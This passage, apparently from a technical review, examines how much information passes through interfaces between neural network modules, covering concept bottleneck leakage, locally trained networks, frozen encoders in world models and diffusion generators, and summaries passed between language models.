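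How much an interface can carry depends as much on the receiving model as on the interface's width. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take input vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the Llama model recovered passages about three times as long. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

None of this saves storage, because the vector for 1,568 tokens takes up more bits than the plain text. It is surprising that a frozen model can recover the text from such a vector without being trained to.

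These vectors would also be hard to inspect. When the search started from different random numbers, it found different vectors for the same text, often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Blends of two vectors for the same text produced errors. An observer comparing interface values could easily miss that two of them encoded the same passage.

### What ordinary training puts in the channel

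Finding one of these vectors could take 10 to 20 minutes for a long text. Kuratov and colleagues note that networks that learn to compress text in a single pass usually manage only about 10 tokens per vector without loss. So the same kind of interface can carry over a hundred times more than ordinary senders put into it. The higher figure is relevant if anything in training rewards the sender for packing in extra information, as joint training can.

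Training on a classification task often reduces the information a layer carries. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one slightly noisy unit and four inputs, three of which belong to the same class. If the inputs are equally likely and the noise leaves all four values distinguishable, the unit carries 2 bits. If training moves the three same-class values so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable, the unit carries only 0.81 bits, even though its capacity hasn't changed.

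Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this gap in nine standard image networks. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Among layers that read patches wider than a single position, the score fell in seven of the networks from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. They then replaced each layer's weights with weights trained for reconstruction, keeping the same number of units. Nearly every layer scored higher with the new weights, so the number of units did not account for all of the loss.

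Four layers of ResNet50 each compress 1,152 numbers into 128, but their scores for reconstructed variance were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Much of the difference comes from how varied the incoming patches are, since patches that differ in only a few ways are easier to compress. The scores are lower limits on what the layers keep, because larger decoders recovered more from the narrow layers. They also measure variance, not bits, so a small detail that matters a great deal to a receiver may hardly affect them.

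### Measuring an interface made of text

The interface between two models can also be ordinary text. In many current AI systems, a small model summarises long documents for a larger one, which answers the user's question. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) calls the small model a compressor and the larger one a predictor, and measures how much information about the document the summary contains. Both models see the question, so the measurement covers only what the summary adds to the question.

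The estimator needs a set of N documents and several summaries of each. For every summary, a language model computes the probability of its exact wording given the document it came from, and the average probability of that wording across all N documents. The estimate is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over all summaries. With 20 documents, a summary that is equally likely for any of them scores 0 bits, one that fits only two of them, equally well, scores 3.3, and one that fits only its own scores 4.3.

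The estimate can't exceed log2(N) bits, where N is the number of documents, so the limit is 4.3 bits for the 20 documents used in the main tests. It measures how well a summary distinguishes its document from the others, so a summary could reach the maximum and still omit most of the document's contents. Compressors with 1 to 3 billion weights sometimes gave nonsense high probabilities, so for most compressors He and colleagues took the probabilities used in the estimate from a model with 7 or 8 billion weights from a different family. Changing that model shifted all the estimates up or down but left the trends the same.

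In a test on the medical records of 20 fictional patients, replacing a Qwen-2.5 compressor of 1.5 billion weights with one of 7 billion made the final answers 1.6 times as accurate. The summaries were 4.6 times shorter and carried 5.4 times as much information per token. These ratios imply that the total information per summary rose by only about a fifth, so most of the gain per token came from the summaries being shorter. The true increase may have been bigger, because the estimates for the larger compressors were close to the estimator's maximum.

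Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion weights helped much less, raising accuracy by at most 12% on the medical records and 1% on financial reports. Predictors also did no better with a compressor from their own model family than with one from another. On a collection of web pages, the model was less uncertain about the correct answers when the measured information in the summaries was higher. The correlation between information and perplexity was −0.84.

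Asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length of the summaries but had little effect on accuracy or measured information, so space was evidently not the limit. He and colleagues sorted the compressors' faulty summaries by type of error: 36% contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer and 30% left out necessary details. In one case, the question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The records listed the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone. The summary mentioned a brain tumour and the lymph nodes but covered the rest with the phrase "multiple metastases", so the predictor could only answer that there were several unspecified locations.

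## What a frozen layer reveals beyond its objective

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a sequentially trained sender's units can carry information about the downstream task beyond what the concepts imply, even though the sender learns only from concept labels. The opposite expectation has persisted, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still calls strictly sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol".

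### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and an interface of two units, one giving the sender's confidence that the digit is a 4 and the other its confidence that the digit is a 5. They then removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. The correct value of both units was now always "no", so the true concept labels carried 0 bits about whether a digit was odd or even.

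The sender had two hidden layers of 128 units and a final activation function that kept its outputs between 0 and 1. After training it on the concept labels, the team froze it and trained a receiver with the same architecture to tell odd digits from even ones using only the sender's two confidence values. The receiver classified 69% of the test images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

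A receiver can't get more information about the input than the interface carries. Answering an evenly balanced yes-or-no question with 69% accuracy takes at least 0.11 bits, so the two units carried at least that much information about a property independent of their training labels.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a smaller sender and with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Their receiver was a simple lookup that gave each image the majority answer of the three training images with the most similar interface values. Over ten runs, it averaged 67.3% with graded values and 50.5% after the researchers rounded those values to yes or no.

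In the same test with no digits missing, the hard units gave 59.6%, about what one would expect from knowing the answer for a fifth of the digits and guessing the rest. Graded values gave 64.2%. The extra information is therefore not limited to concepts that never occur.

### How a confidence value preserves the layout of the data

Each of these units computes a score and then maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The score is zero at the decision boundary, rises with distance on one side, and falls with distance on the other. A graded value therefore shows how far an input lies from the boundary as well as which side it is on.

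Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points on a plane, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The final task is to classify each point as A or B, where the clusters alternate between A and B from lowest to highest. The true concept label is useless for this, because each half of the plane contains one cluster of each class. But if the unit's score is the height, its values for the four clusters are about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. A receiver can learn that the first and third values mean A and the others B.

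In tests, a receiver with graded values was right 85.6% of the time, while one with hard values was right 49.5% of the time. In a version where no point had the concept, as with the missing digits, the figures were 98.1% and 47.4%.

The same principle applies to images of digits, which have hundreds of dimensions instead of two. Mahinpei and colleagues calculated the first principal component, the single direction along which the images vary most. An image's position along it was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. This position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" unit and −0.67 with the "is a 5" unit. Nobody trained the units to encode it. They correlated with it because their distances from the boundary changed along the same direction.

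How much of the layout survives depends on the sender's design. In a second sequential test, Mahinpei and colleagues used points with two measurements, three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes-or-no task. A network that received the true concept labels got 74.5% of the answers right. The frozen sender identified the correct concept only 87.0% of the time, yet a receiver trained on its outputs reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network working directly from the measurements. When the team squeezed the sender's unbounded outputs into the range from 0 to 1, the receiver's accuracy fell to 89.5%.

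So the receiver did better on the final task with a sender that made mistakes than with perfect concept labels. It is therefore risky to infer anything about the concepts from a receiver's accuracy. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a unit for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease very well even if tremors and the disease were only weakly related in the data.

### Concepts that mean nothing

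The digits 4 and 5 are related to odd and even numbers, which could explain the result, so Mahinpei and colleagues also tested random concepts. They took 500 training images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, and added up the weighted pixel values. An image had the concept if its total fell below a random threshold. They then trained a sender on these labels, froze it, and trained a receiver to tell odd from even. For comparison, they trained other receivers on the hard form of the same concepts.

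| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the 784 pixels reached 99%, so a hundred meaningless graded concepts preserved most of what the task required.

The hard values also did much better than chance. One yes-or-no answer splits the images into two groups, and several together narrow down where an image lies. The random weights probably made this easier. Since none of them was negative, each total roughly tracks the amount of ink in the image, and each concept indicates whether there is less ink than some threshold. A few such thresholds can separate a thin 1 from a heavy 0. This would also explain why the hard values stopped improving at about 78%, since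 more thresholds on ink add little information.

### What joint training adds

Under joint training, the sender can learn to carry useful information instead of doing so only by accident. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task based on three independent random numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. The network receives seven values computed from these numbers and must decide whether at least two of the three are positive. The interface has two units, labelled with the signs of the first and second numbers only.

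Half of the time, the first two numbers have the same sign and settle the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on the third. Anyone who knows only the two true labels can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. Most of the reported scores are AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best possible AUC from the two true labels is 0.875, and a network trained on them reached exactly that. The jointly trained model, with its two units, reached 0.999.

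The information about the third number had gone into the units for the other two. With λ, the weight on the concept error, at 0.1, each unit still predicted its own concept well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third, unlabeled unit did not remove this information from the first two, and what the new unit represented varied from run to run. Even when all three concepts had labels and units, each unit predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, although the numbers were independent.

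The two true labels leave an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and the jointly trained units supplied nearly all of the missing information. In the digit experiment, the frozen sender supplied at least 0.11 bits of the missing 1. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and Mahinpei and colleagues trained every bottleneck model on the toy task jointly. Still, the contrast fits how each training method affects the sender. In joint training, the gradient of the final error pushes the sender's weights towards any encoding that helps the receiver. Sequential training removes that pressure, so the units carry whatever information happens to vary with distance from their own boundaries. For digits, this included a direction that separates odd from even fairly well. For another task, it might include almost nothing useful, and we can't tell in advance from the training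 objective.

Independent training doesn't remove this incidental information, because it trains the sender exactly as sequential training does, but it gives the receiver no chance to learn what the gradations mean. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Margeloiu and colleagues that joint and sequential models tend to encode extra information about the input, while independent ones behave best. Any such difference between sequential and independent models must come from the receiver.

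Galliamov and colleagues' results on bird species suggest that joint training gains accuracy mainly through the gradations in concept values. Joint training reached 70.8% and independent training 63.9% with graded values, compared with 65.0% and 64.4% with hard values. Concept accuracy was 95.6% in all four cases. Some of the gap with graded values must arise because the independent receiver was not trained on them. On photographs of animals, the advantage of joint training was 2.4 percentage points with graded values and 1.7 with hard ones, so rounding removed much less of it than on bird species.

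The label "zero-leakage protocol" is therefore too strong. The model in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* identified 72.1% of bird species from 16 sequentially trained concepts. The paper attributes this mainly to a good choice of concepts, which may be right, but if the units were graded, incidental information could also have contributed.

### Defining leakage

A unit should carry some information about the final task and about other concepts, because the concept it represents does. For example, knowing that a bird has black wings helps predict its species and whether it has any dark feathers. Only information beyond what the concept itself carries counts as leakage.

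Let c_i be the true value of concept i, ĉ_i the value of the unit that reports it, and y the correct final answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, who argues that some leakage is worth keeping, distinguishes two kinds:

- **Task leakage:** I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y). The unit carries more information about the final answer than the true concept does.
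- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(ĉ_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j), where j is a different concept from i. The unit carries more information about another concept than its own true concept does.

In the digit experiment, the true labels never varied, so I(c_i; y) was zero and all the information the units carried about odd and even was leakage. But for the random concepts in hard form, the true labels already contained the information about odd and even, so a unit that predicts them perfectly has no leakage by this definition. An interface can therefore pass the test while transmitting a good deal of information that its designer never intended it to.

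### Estimating it unit by unit

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these definitions into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score for unit i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the entropy of the final answer. If the answer is a balanced yes-or-no question, the true concept gives 0.2 bits about it and the unit gives 0.5, the score is 0.3. The interconcept leakage score for units i and j is

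ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

It measures how much more closely two units are related than their true concepts are. Averaging over units or pairs gives one score of each kind for the whole model.

Since the units take graded values, Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from distances between examples. For each example, the estimator finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts the examples within that distance on each variable alone. Lower counts indicate a stronger relationship between the variables.

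The scores were applied to three artificial datasets, the bird photographs and a set of skin lesions. Independently trained models with hard values scored close to zero everywhere. In jointly trained models with graded values, leakage fell as λ rose, but only to a minimum above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, some models learned the final task badly or began to leak more. The minimum was higher for units with unlimited values than for units limited to values from 0 to 1. Removing concepts from the training labels increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving the model a receiver too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9.

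Ordinary accuracy figures can miss all of this. On one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues trained two models, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01, and both got every concept and final answer right. They then overwrote the interface values with the true concepts. The first model's accuracy stayed perfect, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points because its receiver depended on something other than the concepts.

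*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studied jointly trained models that combine text and images. It found less task leakage in units that detected their concepts at least moderately well than in units that detected them poorly. Units with more of one kind of leakage also tended to have more of the other.

### How far to trust the estimates

Parisini and colleagues checked their scores against the loss of accuracy when true values replace all the interface values. This loss correlated with their task leakage score at 0.72 for birds, 0.49 for skin lesions, and between 0.54 and 0.84 on the artificial data. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation was 0.44 for birds and −0.06 for skin lesions. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) introduced this older score in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. To compute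 it, one trains a small network to predict concept j from unit i and compares the result with a prediction from the true concept i. Parisini and colleagues found that it varied a lot between repeated measurements and was well above zero even for hard, independently trained models. Part of the reason may be that it also counts information a unit lacks, so a unit that detects its own concept poorly raises the score.

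The newer scores also have limitations. Because they subtract one total from another, gains and losses can cancel. If a unit's mistakes remove 0.1 bits of information about the task and unrelated information adds 0.1 bits, its task leakage score is zero. The scores also cover at most two units at a time, so they can miss information about the task that appears only when a receiver combines several units, as with the coin toss and the interface value that together revealed a bird's wings. The entropy of a graded unit depends on how precisely one reads it, which makes interconcept scores harder to compare between models than task scores.

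A hard interface can still leak information, although Parisini and colleagues assume that it is leak-free by definition. If a unit for spotted wings wrongly outputs "yes" mainly for one plain-winged species, its errors help identify that species. In the models that Parisini and colleagues measured, the effect was too small to detect.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid the first two problems by treating the interface as a whole. They define leakage as

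I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c stands for all the true concepts and ĉ for all the interface values. This is the amount by which the interface values reduce the uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows every true concept. For the two labels in the toy task, H(y | c) is 0.5 bits, so that is the most the interface could leak.

To estimate how much the interface values reveal about y beyond the true concepts, Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict y, one from the true concepts alone and one from the concepts and the interface values. They adjust both so that confidence matches accuracy, then subtract the second classifier's average prediction error, measured as remaining uncertainty about y, from the first's. A weak classifier leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Some estimates were negative, which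 is impossible for the true quantity.

They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how many input features shaped the concepts and how many leaked into the interface values. The estimates moved in the right direction in nearly all settings, but their reliability depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests, another tree-based method, often gave negative values or barely responded to changes in leakage. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, also with artificial data, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, in agreement with Parisini and colleagues.

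Neither team measured a sequentially trained sender. Parisini and colleagues say sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, but they cite experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues that show sequentially trained senders leak without comparing the two regimes on the same task. No one has yet measured how much freezing the sender first typically reduces leakage.

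## What a frozen layer discards

The opposite of leakage is also common. Training a layer for one objective can remove information that a later network needs. If the layer is then frozen, training the later network can't recover that information.

Suppose someone trains the sender of the bird network only to separate water birds from land birds. That objective doesn't reward the sender for distinguishing a mallard from a teal, so it may give both ducks the same interface values. A receiver trained later to name species can then only guess between them. In a milder case, the values for the two ducks differ, but the new receiver fails to learn the difference, although another receiver could. Both cases lower accuracy, but only the second can be fixed without changing the sender.

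Mutual information doesn't distinguish well between information that a layer has destroyed and information that it has only made hard to recover. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that a noise-free network with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions almost never loses information in the strict sense. In practice, information counts as absent if no reasonable receiver can recover it, and recovery by a single receiver proves that it was present.

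### Networks trained in separate pieces

The best evidence that information has been discarded comes from networks whose parts never receive each other's gradients. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) divided image-recognition networks into K consecutive modules of equal depth. Their main test used ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They attached a small classifier to the end of each module and trained the module to help that classifier identify each photograph's class. Values passed forward through the whole network, but each module's gradient stopped at its own first layer.

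The network misclassified 7.37% of the test images when trained as a whole, 10.30% with two modules, and 24.59% with sixteen.

To find out why, the team froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the output of every layer. The first separately trained module's output was much easier to classify than the output of the same layers in the network trained as a whole. Later modules improved on it only slightly, while the network trained as a whole kept improving up to its last layer, and its final output was easier to classify than that of the last module.

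Wang and colleagues then estimated how much information each layer retained about the image and its label. For the image, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct the photograph from the layer's values, and gave the layer a higher score when the decoder's error was lower. For the label, they trained a new ResNet-32 on the layer's values and used its test accuracy as the score. A ResNet-32 can process the values much further than a linear classifier can, so it can pick up information that a linear classifier would miss.

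In the network trained as a whole, the label score stayed level from the first layer to the last while the image score gradually fell, because the network was dropping detail that didn't matter for the class. In the separately trained networks, both scores fell within the first few modules. Wang and colleagues call this information collapse. They argue that an early module has too few layers to use everything relevant in the image, so training favours features that immediately help the module's own classifier over those that only a deeper network could use.

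Neither score measures information in bits. A low label score shows only that a fresh ResNet-32 couldn't use whatever label information remained in the processed values. But the same kind of network classifies about 93% of the original photographs correctly, so its low score on the processed values is fairly strong evidence that some label information was lost.

In a further check, the team pasted a handwritten digit onto a background photograph at one of 64 positions and trained networks to name the background, the digit or the position. Whichever property they chose, networks trained as a whole kept the information about it through all their layers, while networks trained in four modules usually kept less.

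### Rewarding a module for keeping its input

If modules discard too much, one remedy is to reward them for keeping more. Let x be the image, y its label, h the module's output and r whatever in the image is irrelevant to the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. Wang and colleagues want h to retain much of x but little of r, so their ideal objective is to minimise

α[−I(h;x) + β I(r;h)],

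where α and β set the strength of the two terms. Nobody can measure I(r;h) directly, because that would require isolating everything irrelevant. But r and y are independent, and both reach h only through x, so I(r;h) can be at most I(h;x) − I(h;y). Substituting this limit leaves two terms that can be estimated:

−α(1 − β) I(h;x) − αβ I(h;y).

In practice, InfoPro (short for "information propagation") trains each module to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, one from a small decoder that rebuilds the image and one from a small network that predicts the label.

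These were the errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.37% for the network trained as a whole:

| What each module trains for | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, with a one-layer classifier | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Label, with a larger classifier | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
| Label and reconstruction (InfoPro) | 8.13% | 8.64% | 11.40% | 14.23% |
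| InfoPro with a contrastive label objective | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

The second row shows an earlier method by Belilovsky and colleagues, run with the same helper networks as InfoPro. The contrastive objective in the last row pulls together the outputs for images of the same class and pushes apart the outputs for images of different classes.

With sixteen modules, the larger classifier accounts for 8.4 percentage points of the improvement and reconstruction for only 2.0. A plausible reason is that a module with a stronger classifier doesn't have to produce output that a single layer can classify, so it can pass on information that is less processed. Even the best version made far more errors than the network trained as a whole.

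In these runs all modules trained at the same time, so the early ones were still changing while the later ones learned. Wang and colleagues also tested sequential training, in which each module is finished and frozen before the next one trains, on a 110-layer network. With two modules the error was 7.34%, compared with 6.42% for simultaneous training and 6.50% for the network trained as a whole. With four it was 8.39%, compared with 7.30% for simultaneous training. Sequential training therefore raised the error by about one percentage point over simultaneous training. The team suggests that the noise in unfinished modules' outputs helps training.

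Dividing a network into two modules for training may not reduce its accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 101-layer network had an error rate of 21.85% when trained in two InfoPro modules and 22.03% when trained as a whole.

### Sending the image round the interface

Better local objectives can slow the loss of information about the label but can't reverse it. *Go Beyond End-to-End Training* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives this from the data processing inequality, which implies that this information can't increase from one module to the next. Each additional module can still improve on the previous one's prediction, so the final accuracy rises towards a limit that every cut between modules may lower.

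One remedy, called context supply, gives later modules a second source of information. In one version, a small trained encoder compresses the original image and adds the result to the module's input. In another, the module also receives the previous module's input. With sixteen modules on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 16.21% to 10.32% with the image, 15.30% with the previous module's input, and 10.14% with both.

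The difference between the two versions fits the finding that most of the information loss happens in the first few modules, since by the middle of the network the preceding module's input has already lost information. But the encoders also give every module extra trainable layers, so some of the gain may come from those layers instead of from restored information. With only two modules, context supply did no better than InfoPro.

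For anyone who wants to inspect the network, the drawback is that the added path is a side channel.

### Information that new layers fail to use

A receiver can also fail when all the information it needs is present. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues showed this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained an eight-layer network on half of ImageNet's classes, and it named the right class out of 500 for 62.5% of test images. For each n from 1 to 7, they then copied the network's first n layers, froze them, and retrained the layers above from new random weights on the same images and classes.

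The original upper layers had reached full accuracy using the same outputs from the frozen layers, so those outputs contained the necessary information. When the upper layers were retrained above one or two frozen layers, the network did as well as the original. It did worse with three to six frozen layers, especially four or five, but nearly matched the original with six or seven.

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop to co-adaptation. While all layers train together, neighbouring layers develop features that work only in combination. Once the lower layers are frozen, gradient descent may fail to find the matching upper features again. When the frozen layers reach nearly to the output, only one or two layers have to be relearned, which seems easy enough. When the team let the copied layers train along with the new ones, the drop disappeared.

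They also trained the new upper layers on the other 500 classes. Features from the first two layers transferred almost perfectly, and later ones transferred less and less well. Comparing these results with the same-task experiment separates two causes of the loss. Broken co-adaptation caused most of it in layers 3 to 5, in the middle of this network, where new upper layers had the most difficulty using the frozen features. In layers 6 and 7, near the top, most of the loss came from features too specialised for the original classes, which is closer to the duck example.

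The network was designed before several changes made deep networks much easier to train, so the drop in accuracy at the middle layers may be smaller in current designs. The experiment still shows why a receiver's low accuracy is weak evidence about what information an interface contains.

### The price of fixed concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the interface should keep. Koh and colleagues measured what this costs by comparing the three training methods with an ordinary network that had the same layers but no concept labels. For the x-rays, the figure is the root mean square error on a four-grade scale from 0 to 3:

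| Training | Wrong bird species | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the birds, training the sender on concepts alone added more than four percentage points of error compared with joint training, and more than six compared with the ordinary network. On the x-rays, it added no error. Radiologists use the same ten clinical signs to assign the grade, so a sender trained to report the signs keeps the information the receiver needs. A sequential model also needed less data there, matching the ordinary network after training on about a quarter of the x-rays.

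The bird task is also easier for fixed concepts than it looks. The attribute labels came from individual crowdworkers who were not bird experts and often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with a majority vote for each species. If crowdworkers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got that label, whatever its own photograph showed. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

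After this averaging, the concept labels depend only on the species. Training the sender to predict them is close to training it to recognise species, and if no two species share the same pattern of labels, a perfect sender would let the receiver classify every bird correctly. In that case, the receiver's errors must come mainly from the sender's mistakes. The sender got 3.4% of concepts wrong, or nearly four of the 112 per photograph. Labels that described each photograph individually would probably leave out more of the information the receiver needs, so training the sender separately could lead to more errors.

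Discarding information can also help. Koh and colleagues made a version of the bird collection in which each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network had learned to rely on the backgrounds, and its error rate on the test was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the concept models. Many species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to any one background than a species is. This protection depends on both the set of concepts and the change, and Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set to provide it.

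### An image encoder trained without the task

When nobody knows in advance what the receiver will need, an obvious choice is to train the sender to reproduce its input. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built game-playing agents this way from three modules trained one after another:

1. An image encoder compressed each frame of the game, 12,288 numbers in all, into 32 numbers for a car-racing game or 64 for the shooting game Doom. It trained on frames from 10,000 rounds of random play, and its main objective was to let a decoder rebuild the frame.
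2. A memory network learned to predict the next compressed frame.
3. A controller chose the actions from the compressed frame and the memory network's internal state. It had only 867 weights in the racing game, and it was the only module trained on the score.

The encoder had no information about what earned points. In Doom, the rebuilt frames reproduced the irrelevant brick pattern on the side walls but sometimes showed the wrong number of monsters. In the racing game, they failed to show the road tiles, which the agent earns points by driving over. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that training without the task can't identify what will be useful for it. The encoder's error was the squared difference between pixels, which probably made these mistakes worse, because a large wall then counts for more than a faint line on the road.

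The racing agent nevertheless averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks. The game counts as solved at 900, and the best earlier result was 838. Without the memory network, the average was 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. So the most harmful omission from the 32 numbers was apparently information about movement, which a single frame doesn't show and the memory network supplied. A blurred reconstruction also doesn't prove that the 32 numbers left out the tiles, since the decoder may have failed to draw them.

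Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the encoder together with a memory network that also predicts rewards. The encoder would then focus on what matters for the task, but it might need retraining for a different one. Later work largely accepted this tradeoff. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Dreamer family of agents merged the vision and memory modules into one jointly trained model.

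### Image generators inside a frozen autoencoder

Many current image generators use the same arrangement on a larger scale. Engineers first train an autoencoder and freeze it, then train a generator, usually a diffusion transformer, to turn random noise step by step into values like those the encoder produces. The decoder converts the result into a picture. Details that the encoder discards never reach the generator during training.

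The encoder of SD-VAE, the autoencoder in the Stable Diffusion generator, reduces a picture of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. It is trained mainly to reconstruct pictures. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced it with DINOv2, a frozen network trained to produce features for recognising images. Many researchers believed that such networks discard the fine detail needed to rebuild a picture. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) lists the size of the DINOv2 interface as 196,608 numbers, as many as in the picture, so it isn't a bottleneck.

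The usual measure of quality is FID, which compares the statistics of a recognition network's activations on two sets of images. Lower scores are better. With a newly trained decoder, images rebuilt from DINOv2's values scored 0.49, compared with 0.62 for SD-VAE, so those values evidently retained much of the detail. But FID compares whole sets of images, so a decoder can score well by inventing plausible texture that wasn't in the original.

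Class information showed the reverse pattern. A linear probe identified the right ImageNet class 84.5% of the time from DINOv2's values, but only 8.0% of the time from SD-VAE's. The decoder can rebuild recognisable pictures from SD-VAE's values, so they must contain much information about the class, but a linear probe recovers little of it.

The richer interface was still harder for a standard generator to use. A large diffusion transformer reached an FID of 7.13 with SD-VAE and 23.08 with DINOv2. Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to layer width by training small generators to reproduce a single image. DINOv2 describes each image patch with 768 numbers. Generators with layers 384 units wide failed, even with twice the depth, but those with layers at least 768 units wide succeeded.

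Diffusion training adds random noise to all 768 numbers independently, and a network that squeezes them through 384 units can't preserve all of that noise. Its error on a single image provably can't fall below (768 − 384)/768, or 0.5. The measured error was 0.52, compared with 0.024 for a generator of matching width.

Zheng and colleagues widened the generator, adjusted the amount of noise used in training and trained the decoder to tolerate small errors. The best version reached an FID of 1.51. They changed only the receiving side, so DINOv2's interface already contained enough information to reach that score.

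The alternative is to change the encoder. A method called REPA-E trains the autoencoder and generator together, using as its signal how well the generator's internal values match those of a frozen vision network. Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionBench*, took three autoencoders tuned in this way, froze them again, and trained a new generator on each. They did the same with the untuned originals. They also trained generators to follow text prompts and scored them with GenEval, a test of whether the picture matches the prompt, on which higher is better:

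| Autoencoder | FID, original | FID, tuned | GenEval, original | GenEval, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 3.55 | 1.67 | 0.559 | 0.625 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 0.640 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.01 | 1.55 | 0.611 | 0.691 |

Every encoder in the table was frozen while its generator trained, so the differences come from what each encoder had been trained for beforehand, not from freezing itself. The vision networks DINOv3 and DINOv2 had never been trained for generation, but their FID scores of 1.74 and 1.96 were nearly as good as those of the tuned autoencoders.

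Leng and colleagues say much of the FID gap reflects how fast the generators learn, and they expect it to narrow with longer training. That is better evidence that information is hard to use than that it is absent. The comparison also slightly favours REPA-E, because the tuned models had help from an additional vision network, and some of the same researchers developed the method.

The text results are relevant to the reuse problem that Ha and Schmidhuber raised. On text prompts, two of the three tuned encoders improved results with a new generator and the third made almost no difference, so tuning an encoder with one generator didn't prevent it from working with another.

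Other systems constrain the encoder more or less than REPA-E does. RPiAE, which *PixelDiT2* (2026) describes, adapts a pretrained vision encoder but penalises it for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. In *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the encoder and a different type of generator jointly throughout, and reach an FID of 1.48. Zheng and colleagues got almost the same score, 1.51, with an encoder they never changed, but the two systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

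## Retraining the sender against a frozen receiver

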